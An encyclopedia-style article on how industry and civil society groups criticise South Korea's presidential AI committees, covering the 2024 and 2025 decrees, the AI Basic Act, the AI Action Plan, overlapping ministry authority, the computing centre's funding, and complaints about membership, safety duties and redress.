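# Criticisms of South Korea's presidential AI committees from industry and civil society

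## What the two committees are and what they can do

South Korea has had two presidential AI committees. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the first, the National AI Committee, on 26 September 2024. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee, which started work on 8 September 2025. In both versions, the president chairs the committee, and its members include ministers and experts from outside government. Koreans call such a body a "control tower", meaning one that sets priorities and settles disputes across ministries, but the term is a poor guide to what the committees can actually do. Industry critics fault the committees mainly over coordination and money. Civil society groups object to who sits on them and how they treat safety and rights. Another complaint is that too much depends on whoever is president and a few appointees.

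### The National AI Committee, 2024

Yoon had promised the committee in April 2024, along with a programme for AI and semiconductors. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists thirty private members, ten members of ministerial rank, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. Yeom Jae-ho, a university president, became vice chair. The committee had five subcommittees, including one for safety and trust. It was to set national AI strategy and coordinate public and private efforts. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* reported from the launch that Yoon had set a target of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027.

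The committee's legal basis was at first a presidential decree rather than a statute. Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'* describes its role as deliberating on and coordinating all AI policy, including research and investment strategy, data centres, regulation, ethical principles and the effects of AI on education and work.

The committee did pass resolutions. At its third meeting, on 20 February 2025, it considered a plan to expand computing capacity, set out in the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, had submitted the paper, so the ministry wrote the policy and the committee approved it. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Committee to Draw the 'Big Picture' for AI Policy* later reported that the martial law and impeachment crises had paralysed the committee. "Paralysed"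 is a little strong, since the February meeting took place during those crises.

### What the 2025 decree changed

Lee had promised during his election campaign to strengthen the committee. The cabinet approved a new decree on 2 September 2025, and it took effect two days later. MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025) describes the body as new in theory but in effect a replacement. The transitional rules support this description, since they ended the old members' terms but kept earlier resolutions valid and left the support staff with the same duties and budget, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*.

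The law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two decrees. The table follows that comparison, and press reports supply the ministerial seats.

| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | One, part-time | Up to three, with a full-time private-sector vice chair |
| Seats for ministers and agency heads | 10 | 13 |
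| Matters for decision | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulatory reform | The same, plus national vision and long-term strategy, coordination of policies and projects between ministries, checks on implementation and results |
| Council of ministries' AI officers | None | Chief AI officers' council |

The ministries of defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small business gained seats, and the Korea Communications Commission and the Digital Platform Government Committee lost theirs. This raised the number of these seats from ten to thirteen.

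Shin & Kim describe the old committee as mainly advisory and expect the new one to take real responsibility for strategy and execution. They made this forecast the day after the decree took effect. The two committees also differ less than this suggests, because the 2024 remit already included coordination. The 2025 decree extended the remit to individual ministries' projects and added the right to check afterwards whether a ministry had kept its commitments.

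The full-time vice chair runs the committee day to day. The post carries ministerial rank (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Im Mun-young held it first, and Ha Jung-woo took over at the end of August 2026.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes both the protection of human rights and dignity and national competitiveness. The Act accordingly supports the industry with research, training data and data centres, and places duties on companies whose systems are generative or "high-impact". High-impact uses include medical devices, loan assessments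 and hiring. Some of the Act's provisions on industry support and company duties are in dispute.

The Act matters for the committee because it replaced a decree, which a cabinet can rewrite in a few months, with a statute. Article 7 establishes the committee and Article 8 sets out its functions, according to the official article list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The president must chair it and private members must form the majority, according to Shin & Kim. The Act's original text still used the committee's 2024 name. An amendment that took effect the same day as the Act changed the name, strengthened the committee's powers to deliberate and decide, and gave its control-tower role a legal basis, Digital Today reported. Article 6 separately requires the science minister to draw up a master plan for AI every three years with other ministries.

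The extent of the committee's powers under the Act is open to interpretation. The Washington think tank ITIF interprets them broadly in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), saying that the committee sets strategy through the master plan, allocates resources across government AI programmes and can "dictate regulatory changes". ITIF would keep the first two powers and remove the third, leaving regulation to the ministries that know each sector. The word "dictate" is hard to reconcile with the committee's work so far, because it has mainly produced recommendations.

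### The other players

Three other actors share the work. The first is the president's senior secretary for AI future planning (the "AI secretary"), who belongs to the presidential office, not the committee. Lee Hae-min has held the post since 1 September 2026. The post also covers biotechnology, climate technology and energy.

The Ministry of Science and ICT leads on AI policy and administers the AI Basic Act. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister. The ministry runs the big projects, including the programme to build domestic AI models, the purchase of graphics processors (the chips used to train such models) and the national AI computing centre.

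The 2025 decree created the chief AI officers' council, which the AI secretary chairs. Its members are the vice ministers responsible for AI in their ministries and deputy heads of local governments. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*, its tasks are to share policy issues, support coordination, and monitor and evaluate how each ministry carries out its AI policies. Park (박, 2026) reported in *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"* that at the council's fifth meeting, on 2 October 2026, Lee Hae-min complained that barriers between ministries slow down good policies.

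When the government filled its vacant AI posts in August 2026, Jang (장, 2026) described the intended division of labour in *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다*. The presidential office, through its AI secretary, is to coordinate ministries, the committee is to develop longer-term strategy with industry and academia, and the science ministry is to handle execution. However, the decree gives coordination between ministries to the committee.

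### The AI Action Plan

The National AI Strategy Committee's main product is the AI Action Plan (*대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026), which it adopted on 25 February 2026. The plan also carries the science ministry's name and serves as the master plan for 2026 to 2028 that Article 6 requires. It contains 99 tasks divided into 326 policy recommendations, most with a named lead ministry and a deadline.

Three policy pillars hold the plan together, and twelve fields sit under them:

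- **An ecosystem for AI innovation:** computing, data and security infrastructure; next-generation technology; talent; AI models; regulatory reform.
- **A nationwide shift to AI:** industry; public services; the regions; culture; defence.
- **A contribution to a global "AI basic society":** welfare, work, education and health care at home; international initiatives abroad.

The first pillar is the most concrete. One of its recommendations is that the science ministry acquire at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors by the end of 2028.

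The committee set the plan's direction on its launch day. Eight subcommittees and six task forces then held over 100 meetings in three months and had a draft ready in November 2025. The process included an overnight debate and a round of discussion in the chief AI officers' council. A briefing for 330 organisations followed on 30 December. Digital Today reports that the committee counts 559 public comments on the plan.

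The timetable was tight. Of the 326 recommendations, 81 were due in the first quarter of 2026, which had about five weeks left when the committee adopted the plan. Another 185 are due later in 2026, and only 60 in 2027 or later.

### From proposal to ministry

A proposal normally starts in a subcommittee. The first eight subcommittees had around ten members each, drawn from the committee's private members and additional specialists. By May 2026 there were ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force. A steering committee above them handles business between full committee meetings. It first met on 11 September 2025 and had met 18 times by late May 2026, roughly once a fortnight. The full committee had met only twice by then, and it held its third meeting on 6 November 2026.

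Ha Jung-woo, not the president, chaired that third meeting. Park (박, 2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* that about 60 members and officials attended and adopted a framework that every ministry is to follow when drafting AI legislation.

The president can also order the committee to draft proposals. In late September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon knocked out 709 public systems. Lee ordered the committee to completely redesign the management of government information systems, and the committee formed a task force two days later. The resulting document, the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), went to the full committee on 25 February 2026, five months after the order.

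The power to deliberate and decide belongs to the committee itself, so a subcommittee's draft binds nobody until the committee adopts it. The Action Plan's summary describes its contents as policy recommendations, but ones that ministries have to carry out by set dates. The powers that Shin & Kim list include checking implementation and managing results, but not penalizing a ministry that misses its date. In practice, enforcement depends on the president's authority over ministers.

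The plan's item on software security shows the limits of the committee's role. The committee was to write a roadmap by March 2026 for a system in which outside researchers can report security flaws and organisations must fix and disclose them. It had a roadmap by May. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service have until the end of 2026 to run a pilot and issue guidelines, and they are to pursue the necessary changes in law during 2027. If they are late, the committee can point this out but cannot do the work for them, and only the National Assembly can pass the law.

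### Who has the money and who does the work

The ministries hold the AI budget, and the committee's role is to review their spending. By the committee's count, the government's AI budget for 2026 came to 9.9 trillion won, spread over 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies. In September 2025, when the government's proposal stood at 10.1 trillion won, the committee said it would go through the projects with the ministries before the projects were announced, and it later published the combined figures. The Ministry of Planning and Budget sets the rules for drawing up budgets. When the Action Plan calls for all government projects to register their AI training data, that ministry has to revise the budget guidelines, in consultation with the science ministry.

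The committee has little control over the money and only slightly more over the work, leading on nine of the 326 recommendations. The science ministry leads on 121, more than a third. The education ministry leads on 32, industry on 31, interior on 25 and defence on 23.

This makes its record hard to assess. For its first anniversary in September 2026, the committee presented its achievements by subcommittee. The list in Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) is long and includes a manufacturing strategy, guidelines for making public data readable by AI, and a larger AI organisation in the defence ministry. Its most frequent verb is "supported". The industry subcommittee also takes credit for a plan to build up a humanoid robot industry, which the Action Plan had assigned to the industry ministry. Both the subcommittee and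 the ministry may have contributed, but the list doesn't show how much of the plan would have existed without the committee.

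## Industry's case: overlapping authorities and slow funding

Industry's first complaint is that several offices steer AI policy at once. In August 2026 Jang reported that companies were watching how the presidential office, the committee and the science ministry would settle who takes the lead. If the boundaries stay unclear, several offices may review the same project, and each decision may need more steps. For example, the committee could get drawn into project details, or the presidential office into carrying out individual policies, though both are the science ministry's job.

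Jang's industry sources are anonymous, and they describe a risk rather than something that has happened to them. None names a company whose project stalled because two offices had overlapping authority. The overlap itself is easier to document than such delays.

### Who steers AI policy

On 30 September 2025, three weeks after the committee started work, the science ministry launched six task forces of its own with about 40 outside experts, according to Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). The task forces cover AI services for the public, scientific research, AI in government, the industrial and start-up ecosystem, talent, and infrastructure. The committee's AI Action Plan also covers talent, infrastructure and AI in government. The goals of the task force on public services include an "AI basic society", which is also the name of a field in the plan.

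The ministry would need expert groups in any case, because it has much of the plan to carry out. But a company with views on AI training or data centres now had two sets of experts to persuade, with no obvious ranking between them.

The government's own list of priorities adds to the overlap. Kim Don-jeong, a professor at Korea University, reports in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026) that five of the Lee government's 123 national tasks concern AI. The science ministry leads four of them and the interior ministry the fifth. The science ministry's tasks include strengthening the role of the presidential committee, so the ministry is responsible for building up the body that is supposed to coordinate it.

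Two more offices became involved in the summer of 2026. Electronic Times reported that on 6 July President Lee told his prime minister, Han Seong-sook, to lead innovation across the civil service and state affairs with "full authority". The two agreed to treat the shift to AI and regulatory reform as core tasks. In August the presidential office appointed Lee Won-ju, an energy official, to the new post of adviser for "mega-projects". Jang plausibly reads this as a way to free the AI secretary to coordinate between ministries. However, the committee also intends to coordinate policy around the government's three mega-projects: semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI in robots and other machines). A company planning a large data centre could reasonably take its problem to the adviser, the committee, the prime minister's office or the science ministry.

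### What this costs a company

An official, rather than a company or trade body, described the most concrete obstacle on record. At his first press conference as full-time vice chair, on 31 August 2026, Ha Jung-woo said it was difficult to get administrative approvals for AI data centres, Nam reported.

The National Assembly had already tried to deal with this by passing a special act on AI data centres on 7 May, which revises the rules on permits, power supply and location, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[AI Powerhouse Dream, Interim Report Card]①AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*. The act exempts some data centres outside the Seoul region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid, provided they are below a certain size. Its special terms for buying power directly from producers cover only renewable energy. Almost four months later, Ha still named approvals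 as a problem.

This case only partly supports the complaint about overlap. A builder needs permits and a grid connection no matter who leads national AI strategy, and merging the committee with the AI secretary's office would not speed up either. But the case does show why companies want an effective control tower, since no ministry can settle permits, power and location alone.

The AI Action Plan provides better evidence that shared responsibility slows things down. The committee counted 288 of the 326 recommendations as on schedule in the first quarter of 2026 and said the other 38 needed more work, but did not name them. The Asia Business Daily then checked the committee's public dashboard and found that, on 1 June, 110 recommendations were close to or past their deadline and carried a warning that they needed risk management. Most of them involved other ministries besides the science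 ministry. These include recommendations on training data for medical AI, shared by the science, health and defence ministries, and on physical AI and AI chips, shared by the science and industry ministries.

The figure of 110 combines recommendations that were late with ones that were only due soon, and most of the plan's deadlines fall in 2026. The newspaper also does not give the share of all recommendations that involve several ministries. If most do, then most of those at risk of delay would too, even if coordination were not the problem. A government official told the newspaper that the science ministry was short of staff, which could also explain the delays. The newspaper attributes them to slow coordination, which is still the most natural explanation.

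Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also had overlapping roles at the time. He was standing in for the committee's departed vice chair, and his first official job there was to review progress on the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*, which misspells his name. He had more recommendations to carry out than any other minister, so he was reviewing his own ministry's progress along with that of others.

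### The round table of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 the trade newspaper Electronic Times (ETnews) held a round table on the Lee government's first year of AI policy. Park (박, 2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*, reports that the panel judged the year's policies and support programmes to be effective preparation for an AI-based economy. The gains had gone mainly to large companies and memory-chip makers, and the panel wanted the government to spread them to small and mid-sized firms and the rest of the AI industry over its remaining four years. The article's headline also includes a call to reorganise the control tower's role.

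It would be easy to cite this as industry's verdict, but only two of the six guests came from industry:

| Guest | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Kim Dong-hwan | Chief executive of 42Maru, an AI company |
| Park Yeon-jeong | Head of AI at the Korea SW·AI Industry Association |
| Lee Won-tae | Chair of the National AI Strategy Committee's special committee on security |
| Lee Hae-min | Member of the National Assembly |
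| Choi Kyung-jin | President of a scholarly association for AI law |
| Kim Deuk-jung | Vice president of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a public agency |

Lee Won-tae was helping to judge a policy that his own committee had steered, Kim Deuk-jung's agency belongs to the government side, and Lee Hae-min became AI secretary three months later. These ties make the panel's favourable verdict less convincing. They may make its criticism slightly more convincing, because a panel with so many insiders still thought the control tower needed reorganising. Park's summary presents both the verdict and the criticism as the view of the meeting, so neither counts as the trade association's official position.

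Lee Seung-hyun (이, 2026), in *[시론] AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일*, argues that the state spreads its support over scattered research projects. Lee, who teaches at Gachon University's start-up college, gives the example of "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and can guide robots and factories. He wants a single national project that joins data standards for factories, simulation facilities and test sites for robots, and he thinks a reorganised control tower should decide which investments come first.

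Lee Seung-hyun also worries, like the round table, about who benefits. South Koreans cheered when the country secured 260,000 graphics processors, he writes, but those chips are going to large companies such as Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor. Ha conceded a related point on 26 October 2026, when he told a National Assembly forum that there was a gap between policies planned at the centre and what reaches industry in the regions, Electronic Times reported. These complaints concern the government as a whole. The committee can tell ministries that small firms should come first, but it has no support programmes of its own to redirect.

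### The National AI Computing Center

The complaint about slow funding is easiest to test on the National AI Computing Center, because the government published dates and prices for it early. The center is meant to give South Korean researchers and companies enough computing power to build advanced AI models. In the February 2025 paper for the National AI Committee, the then science minister described the country's existing computing resources as far too small for that.

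Money came into it two months later. On 15 April the ministries published a joint plan, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), alongside a supplementary budget proposal with about 1.8 trillion won for AI. They wanted to proceed at three speeds. They would immediately rent the use of 2,600 privately owned graphics processors for 172.3 billion won. By the end of 2025 they would acquire another 10,000 for 1.46 trillion won, so that the centre could begin offering computing power early. The centre itself would belong to a special-purpose company, and the timetable for that was as follows:

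- **May 2025:** the open call for participants closes.
- **August 2025:** the assessment of applications ends.
- **October 2025:** the special-purpose company is set up.
- **November 2025:** the project starts.
- **About 2027:** the centre opens.

The plan also envisaged domestic chips making up up to half of the centre's AI processors by 2030, a demanding aim. Lee Seung-hyun says of such chips in general that private companies hesitate to buy unproven processors in large numbers, and that without buyers the processors never get proven. He therefore wants the state to be the first customer.

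The two parts of the project then moved at different speeds. By June 2026, 13,000 processors bought with the 2025 supplementary budget were in use, according to The Asia Business Daily. That was more than planned in April, and it took little over a year to get from funding to working machines. The charge of slow funding is therefore weak, at least for the chips.

The building took longer. In early August 2026, *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (Park [박], 2026) listed the start of construction among the government's recent steps and described the project as led by the science ministry. That was about nine months after the project was due to start. Some of that time may not be delay, because a building needs a design and permits before construction can begin. But at most about a year and a half remained for the building to open in 2027.

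The National AI Strategy Committee cannot have caused any delay in the call for participants or the assessment, because it did not exist when they were due to finish. The earlier National AI Committee approved the overall plan, and if the plan was unrealistic, it shares the blame with the ministry that wrote it. From September 2025 the new committee had the power to check on progress. Critics can fairly ask whether it pressed the ministry hard enough, but the ministry was responsible for the project and its budget.

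### The complaints of August 2025

Industry's harshest criticism of AI spending in this period was directed at the National Policy Planning Committee, a temporary body that drew up the new government's five-year programme, rather than at either presidential committee. It presented its results on 13 August 2025, and the Asia Business Daily's *National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short* collected reactions from AI companies the same week. The title could confuse readers, because the actual AI Action Plan came six months later from the National AI Strategy Committee, which had not yet been set up when the article appeared.

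An employee of an IT company said the government had repeated its promises, including 50,000 graphics processors, without explaining how it would fulfil them. The head of AI at a large corporation compared the programme to a department store catalogue and thought the government cared too much about chips and too little about data quality. Others found no plan for removing regulations.

Someone at another company worried that a budget with only a general direction would become "blind money", spent on graduate programmes and start-up grants with few results. People in the industry were already joking about quitting their jobs and founding an AI company to collect the subsidies. Start-ups feared they would get too little. Large AI projects require companies to contribute their own money, so start-ups expected support to shift towards firms that could afford this, such as Naver and LG.

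All the speakers were anonymous, and they were reacting to a presentation before any money had been spent. The AI Action Plan has since named lead ministries and set deadlines, which answers part of their complaint about missing detail. Their fear about large firms has only partly come true in the science ministry's project to build domestic AI models. By June 2026 four companies were receiving processors and other support, and two of them, Upstage and Motif Technologies, were start-ups. LG was among the four, but Naver was not.

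The worry about waste is harder to resolve, because a ministry can meet its deadline and still produce something that wasn't worth the money. Nam reported that a year later Ha himself wanted to review whether the domestic model project was still viable and true to its purpose.

### What the officials have changed

The government's strongest reply to the complaint about overlapping authorities is the 2025 decree. Its coordination powers are a real change of authority, although no budget or penalties back them. Most of the company complaints described here came after the decree, so they concern the arrangement that was meant to fix the overlap.

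Ha replied in August 2026 with a pledge to decide quickly, coordinate issues between ministries and "boldly remove obstacles on the ground", according to Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). He also took responsibility for monitoring the AI Action Plan and the mega-projects. He announced no new powers, since the committee had already held the necessary ones for almost a year.

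On 21 September, the science ministry gave a senior post to Um Yeol, an official with long experience in policy and regulation, while Kim Kyung-man, who had run major AI projects, joined the committee, according to ZDNet Korea. Giving the coordinating body someone with project experience seems sensible, but it doesn't change the division of powers.

Lee Hae-min largely agreed with the critics. Her 2 October complaint about barriers between ministries drew on her time in business and the National Assembly, and she promised to do more than listen to ministries' reports. Park reported that the chief AI officers' council had grown from 28 bodies to 42. The new members include the Ministry of Government Legislation, which examines ministries' draft laws, and the agency for national data. Their participation is useful, but enlarging the council gives it no more power over a reluctant ministry and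 may make agreement harder.

The legislative framework of 6 November goes further than any of these statements. It responds to an increase in bills mentioning AI. Park reported 477 in the current National Assembly's first 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. For companies, this extends the problem of overlapping authorities into law, since each ministry can write its own rules for the same technology.

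The framework sorts AI legislation into four fields: development of the technology, its use in other industries, safety and trust, and the prevention of misuse. It directs ministries to build on the AI Basic Act, fill gaps in the law on defence and security, make rules predictable for businesses, and respond immediately when harm occurs. Before proposing a new law, a ministry should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law. Ha told the meeting that more consistent laws would also reassure the public, according to Electronic Times.

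The committee formally adopted this approach, which sets out how ministries should proceed but does not change who has authority. Each ministry still drafts its own bills, and members of the National Assembly, who can introduce bills themselves, are free to ignore it. The first real test will come when a ministry wants its own law and the committee would prefer an amendment.

At the same meeting, the committee decided to create seven task forces for its main projects. It already had thirteen subcommittees, special committees and task forces, so it will have twenty unless it closes some. The new task forces may help the committee get through its work, but they don't address the complaint that there are already too many bodies, and they add to the number.

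## Civil society's case on membership, safety and rights

Civil society groups complain that the offices steering AI policy listen mostly to industry, while companies complain that there are too many of these offices. The fullest version of the civil society case comes from Chang Yeo-kyeong, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a research group that grew out of South Korea's privacy movement.

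In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, an interview the Heinrich Böll Foundation published on 5 June 2026, Chang said the National AI Strategy Committee included very few groups representing citizens and workers, and that roughly 80 percent of its members were men. She said it also largely left out social policy agencies, such as the gender equality ministry and the Fair Trade Commission, and that in practice the science ministry ran it almost entirely.

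### Who sits on the committees

Chang doesn't claim that company executives hold most of the committee's seats, and the official announcements don't show that they do. When the 2024 committee was launched, the Office of the President gave affiliations for six of the 30 private members, the vice chair and the five subcommittee heads.

| Affiliation | Members, out of these six |
|---|---|
| University | 4 |
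| Law firm | 1 |
| Former head of a government committee | 1 |
| Company, union or civic group | 0 |

Companies may well have held many of the other 24 seats. The chief executive of chip maker SK Hynix presented the private sector's investment plans at the first meeting, and the announcement lists no speaker from a union or civic group.

Asia Business Daily reported that the current committee started with 33 private members and another 52 specialists in its subcommittees. These numbers don't show who employs the 85 people, so they can't prove or refute a claim that industry dominates the committee.

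The membership rules help explain the complaint about citizens and workers. The president picks the private members, who were supposed to have expertise in fields such as technology, the economy, the humanities and society under the 2024 rules, according to Asia Business Daily. A union official could qualify as an expert on work, but that criterion doesn't require the president to appoint anyone who represents workers.

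The committee could easily correct Chang's figure of 80 percent if it were wrong. South Korea's Framework Act on Gender Equality sets a general limit of 60 percent for either sex among the appointed members of government committees. Chang doesn't say whether she also counted the ministers, who hold their seats because of their office. If her figure holds for the private members, the committee exceeded the limit by 20 percentage points.

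### Seats and influence

Chang also says that social policy ministries, including health and welfare, had little say in the AI Action Plan. However, the 2025 decree had given the ministers of health, labour and the environment seats on the committee. The gender equality ministry and the Fair Trade Commission did not gain seats.

Chang accepts that the health ministry submitted opinions on the plan, but says consultation is often a formality when industry-minded ministries are in charge. She gives the example of elderly care. Nursing homes cost the state more than care at home, so the government wants people to stay at home longer, and the plan proposes giving households AI care robots while building up the robotics industry. In her view, hardly anyone asked whether the robots would improve care.

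The distinction between having a seat and having influence is reasonable, but the plan only partly supports it. The science ministry leads on far more recommendations than any social ministry, though the education ministry leads on about as many as the industry ministry. A better test would be to compare the health ministry's written opinion with the final text to see what changed.

The charge that the science ministry runs the committee was most accurate when Chang made it. Im Mun-young had left to run for the National Assembly, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was standing in as vice chair. Ha Jung-woo ended that arrangement at the end of August, but some ties to the ministry remain. Kim Kyung-man, who joined the committee in September 2026, headed the ministry's AI policy office just a month earlier.

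Still, "almost entirely" is an exaggeration. Outside experts in the subcommittees drafted the plan, and the AI secretary, not the science minister, chairs the council of chief AI officers.

### What the groups asked for

The groups had voiced concerns about AI policy before the National AI Strategy Committee existed. In July 2025, five of them issued a joint statement that criticized the new government as a whole for its policy of putting AI promotion first, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say*.

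Criticism turned to the committee itself in January 2026, when 17 groups commented on the draft AI Action Plan. They included the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, the consumer federation, women's groups and Chang's institute. The committee had accepted comments for twenty days, from 16 December to 4 January, including the New Year holiday.

According to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026), the groups said the draft promoted AI without adequately addressing its risks, the accountability of AI companies, data protection and people's means of redress. They also feared that a larger role for the National Intelligence Service would increase surveillance, and said there was no democratic control over the plan. In their press notice, the groups argued that the draft, in the name of regulatory reform, assumed the law would change to let a few AI companies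 use personal data and government-held information in its original form.

The committee adopted the final plan about seven weeks after the consultation closed. The plan's summary shows that it kept the three pillars and twelve fields the committee had chosen on its launch day in September 2025. None of the twelve fields has safety, rights or redress in its title, and the one on rules is about "AI regulatory innovation". Individual recommendations can still deal with safety, but the comments did not change the plan's priorities.

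The intelligence service kept a role in the pilot scheme for reporting security flaws. The plan gives the service more to do, which the groups had opposed, though this task is sensible for a security agency and involves no surveillance in itself.

The groups got a little more on public oversight. Anyone can use the committee's dashboard to check whether a ministry is late. But the point of the groups' demand was to give the public influence over what the ministry is supposed to do, and the dashboard doesn't provide that.

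Company accountability and redress are harder to judge from the plan, because a plan for ministries cannot impose duties on companies or give anyone a right to compensation. It can at most direct a ministry to draft a law.

### The meetings with civic groups

Officials answered mainly by inviting the groups to talk. The committee's social subcommittee held a meeting in early 2026 on the part of the draft plan about an "AI basic society", one in which everyone benefits from AI. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Digital Justice Network, two of the 17 groups, took part. Yoo Jae-yeon, who heads the subcommittee, promised several channels of communication, including an online platform for public debate, so that civil society could become "a key partner", Digital Today reported.

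Ha Jung-woo, then AI secretary, and Im Mun-young, then full-time vice chair, attended another meeting, which covered the AI Basic Act as well as the plan. Ha described AI policy as a process of coordinating different interests and forming a social consensus, and said he hoped the groups' experience would be "meaningfully reflected in policy". According to Digital Today, Im said the core goal of AI policy was to guarantee citizens' basic rights through AI and spread its benefits.

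Im's description is hard to reconcile with a plan whose first two pillars are building an AI industry and getting the country to use AI. The published accounts of both meetings come from the committee and also focus on points few would dispute, such as unequal access to AI and the need for public trust. Neither mentions the intelligence service or AI companies' liability. The groups may have raised both issues, but the committee announced no answer to either.

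The science ministry did act on one request from the meeting with Ha and Im, where participants agreed that the country needed AI ethics principles soon. Choi (최, 2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* that the ministry published a first draft in May and received 116 written comments. The second draft, discussed in August, added accountability as a separate principle. Comments can therefore change an official text, at least when it is voluntary, as these principles are. The ministry planned to follow them with a self-assessment checklist for companies.

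### The AI Basic Act

Chang's coalition, AI Civil Action, has focused on the AI Basic Act since the coalition launched in March 2026. She says the science ministry led the drafting and excluded civil society. However, the groups were able to comment in writing. Eight weeks before the Act passed, Chang's institute and three other organisations sent the National Assembly a clause-by-clause opinion on the 11 bills then pending, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). They had sent an earlier opinion that July. A fairer complaint is that lawmakers had the groups' views and made little use of them.

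Five parts of the law matter most in this dispute, and the committee wrote none of them.

| Provision | What it requires | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI (Articles 2 and 34) | Covers AI in listed fields, such as medical devices, hiring and loans, that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Providers must manage risks, explain results where possible and ensure human oversight. | National Assembly |
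| Safety of the largest models (Article 32) | Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. The duty applies above 10²⁶ computing operations in training. | National Assembly for the duty; government decree for the threshold |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 35) | Providers of high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess its effects on basic rights beforehand. | National Assembly |
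| Fines (Article 43) | At most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. | National Assembly |
| Grace period | At least a year of guidance before the government imposes fines. | Government, led by the science ministry |

The committee had some influence over the grace period. At its first meeting, on 8 September 2025, it approved a plan to finish the Act's detailed rules by early October, according to *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development* (Yoo, 2025). Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* reports that the government's plans already included the grace period that day. The committee therefore shares responsibility for it, but complaints about the fines or the definitions are better directed at the National Assembly.

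The weakest point is enforcement. Moon Geun-young (문근영, 2026), who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee, writes in *"내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?" AI열풍 속에 비어 있는 논의들* that there are practically no sanctions for high-impact AI. If a company neglects its duties for high-impact AI, the science ministry can order it to fix the problem, and the company risks the 30 million won fine only if it ignores the order. The grace period rules out such fines until at least 22 January 2027.

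Moon compares this with the European Union, where breaking the transparency rules can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU also bans some uses, including AI that manipulates people subconsciously, while the South Korean Act bans none. The comparison is fair, but South Korea's weaker duties are already law, while the EU, as Moon also notes, has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until the end of 2027 or later.

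Rejected job applicants, for example, may never learn that AI sorted the applications, or where to seek redress. Moon cites a labour ministry survey of the 500 largest companies by sales, in which 21.7 percent of the 396 respondents used AI tools in recruitment. The law on hiring procedures does not require employers to tell applicants. The AI Basic Act counts hiring as high-impact, but its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. An employer that only uses a tool it has bought would usually count as a user, so those duties would not apply to it.

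The rights impact assessment could catch such problems early, but a duty to "endeavour" is close to a recommendation. Chang objects that the science ministry and its agencies review the assessments internally, and says that nobody consulted the National Human Rights Commission, which published its own guidelines on AI and human rights in 2022.

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'*, she describes a case that explains why the timing of assessments matters so much to her. The justice ministry wanted AI systems at airports to track travellers and pick out "suspicious" behaviour. Campaigners stopped the project, but its contractors had already trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records. An assessment before the project began might have prevented that.

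The safety duty for the largest models is weak for a different reason, since it covers so few of them. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A decree sets the number, so the government could lower it without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act.

### The argument for light rules

Companies argue that South Korea has a "golden opportunity" to develop AI and should not waste it on regulation. The international network APC, which works with South Korean digital rights groups, reports that the groups use the same phrase to express a different worry, that the country will miss its chance to set up governance for safe AI. Both claims about timing could be right, since rules are easier to write before an industry has grown without them.

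ITIF makes a more careful version of the industry argument. It wants to narrow the Act's definition of AI to machine-learning systems that work with parameters unknown to the provider or user, so that the law covers only technology that creates new problems. That would spare companies pointless paperwork for ordinary software. It would do little to address the groups' complaints, because an opaque hiring tool would still fall under the Act and its provider would still face the same small fine.

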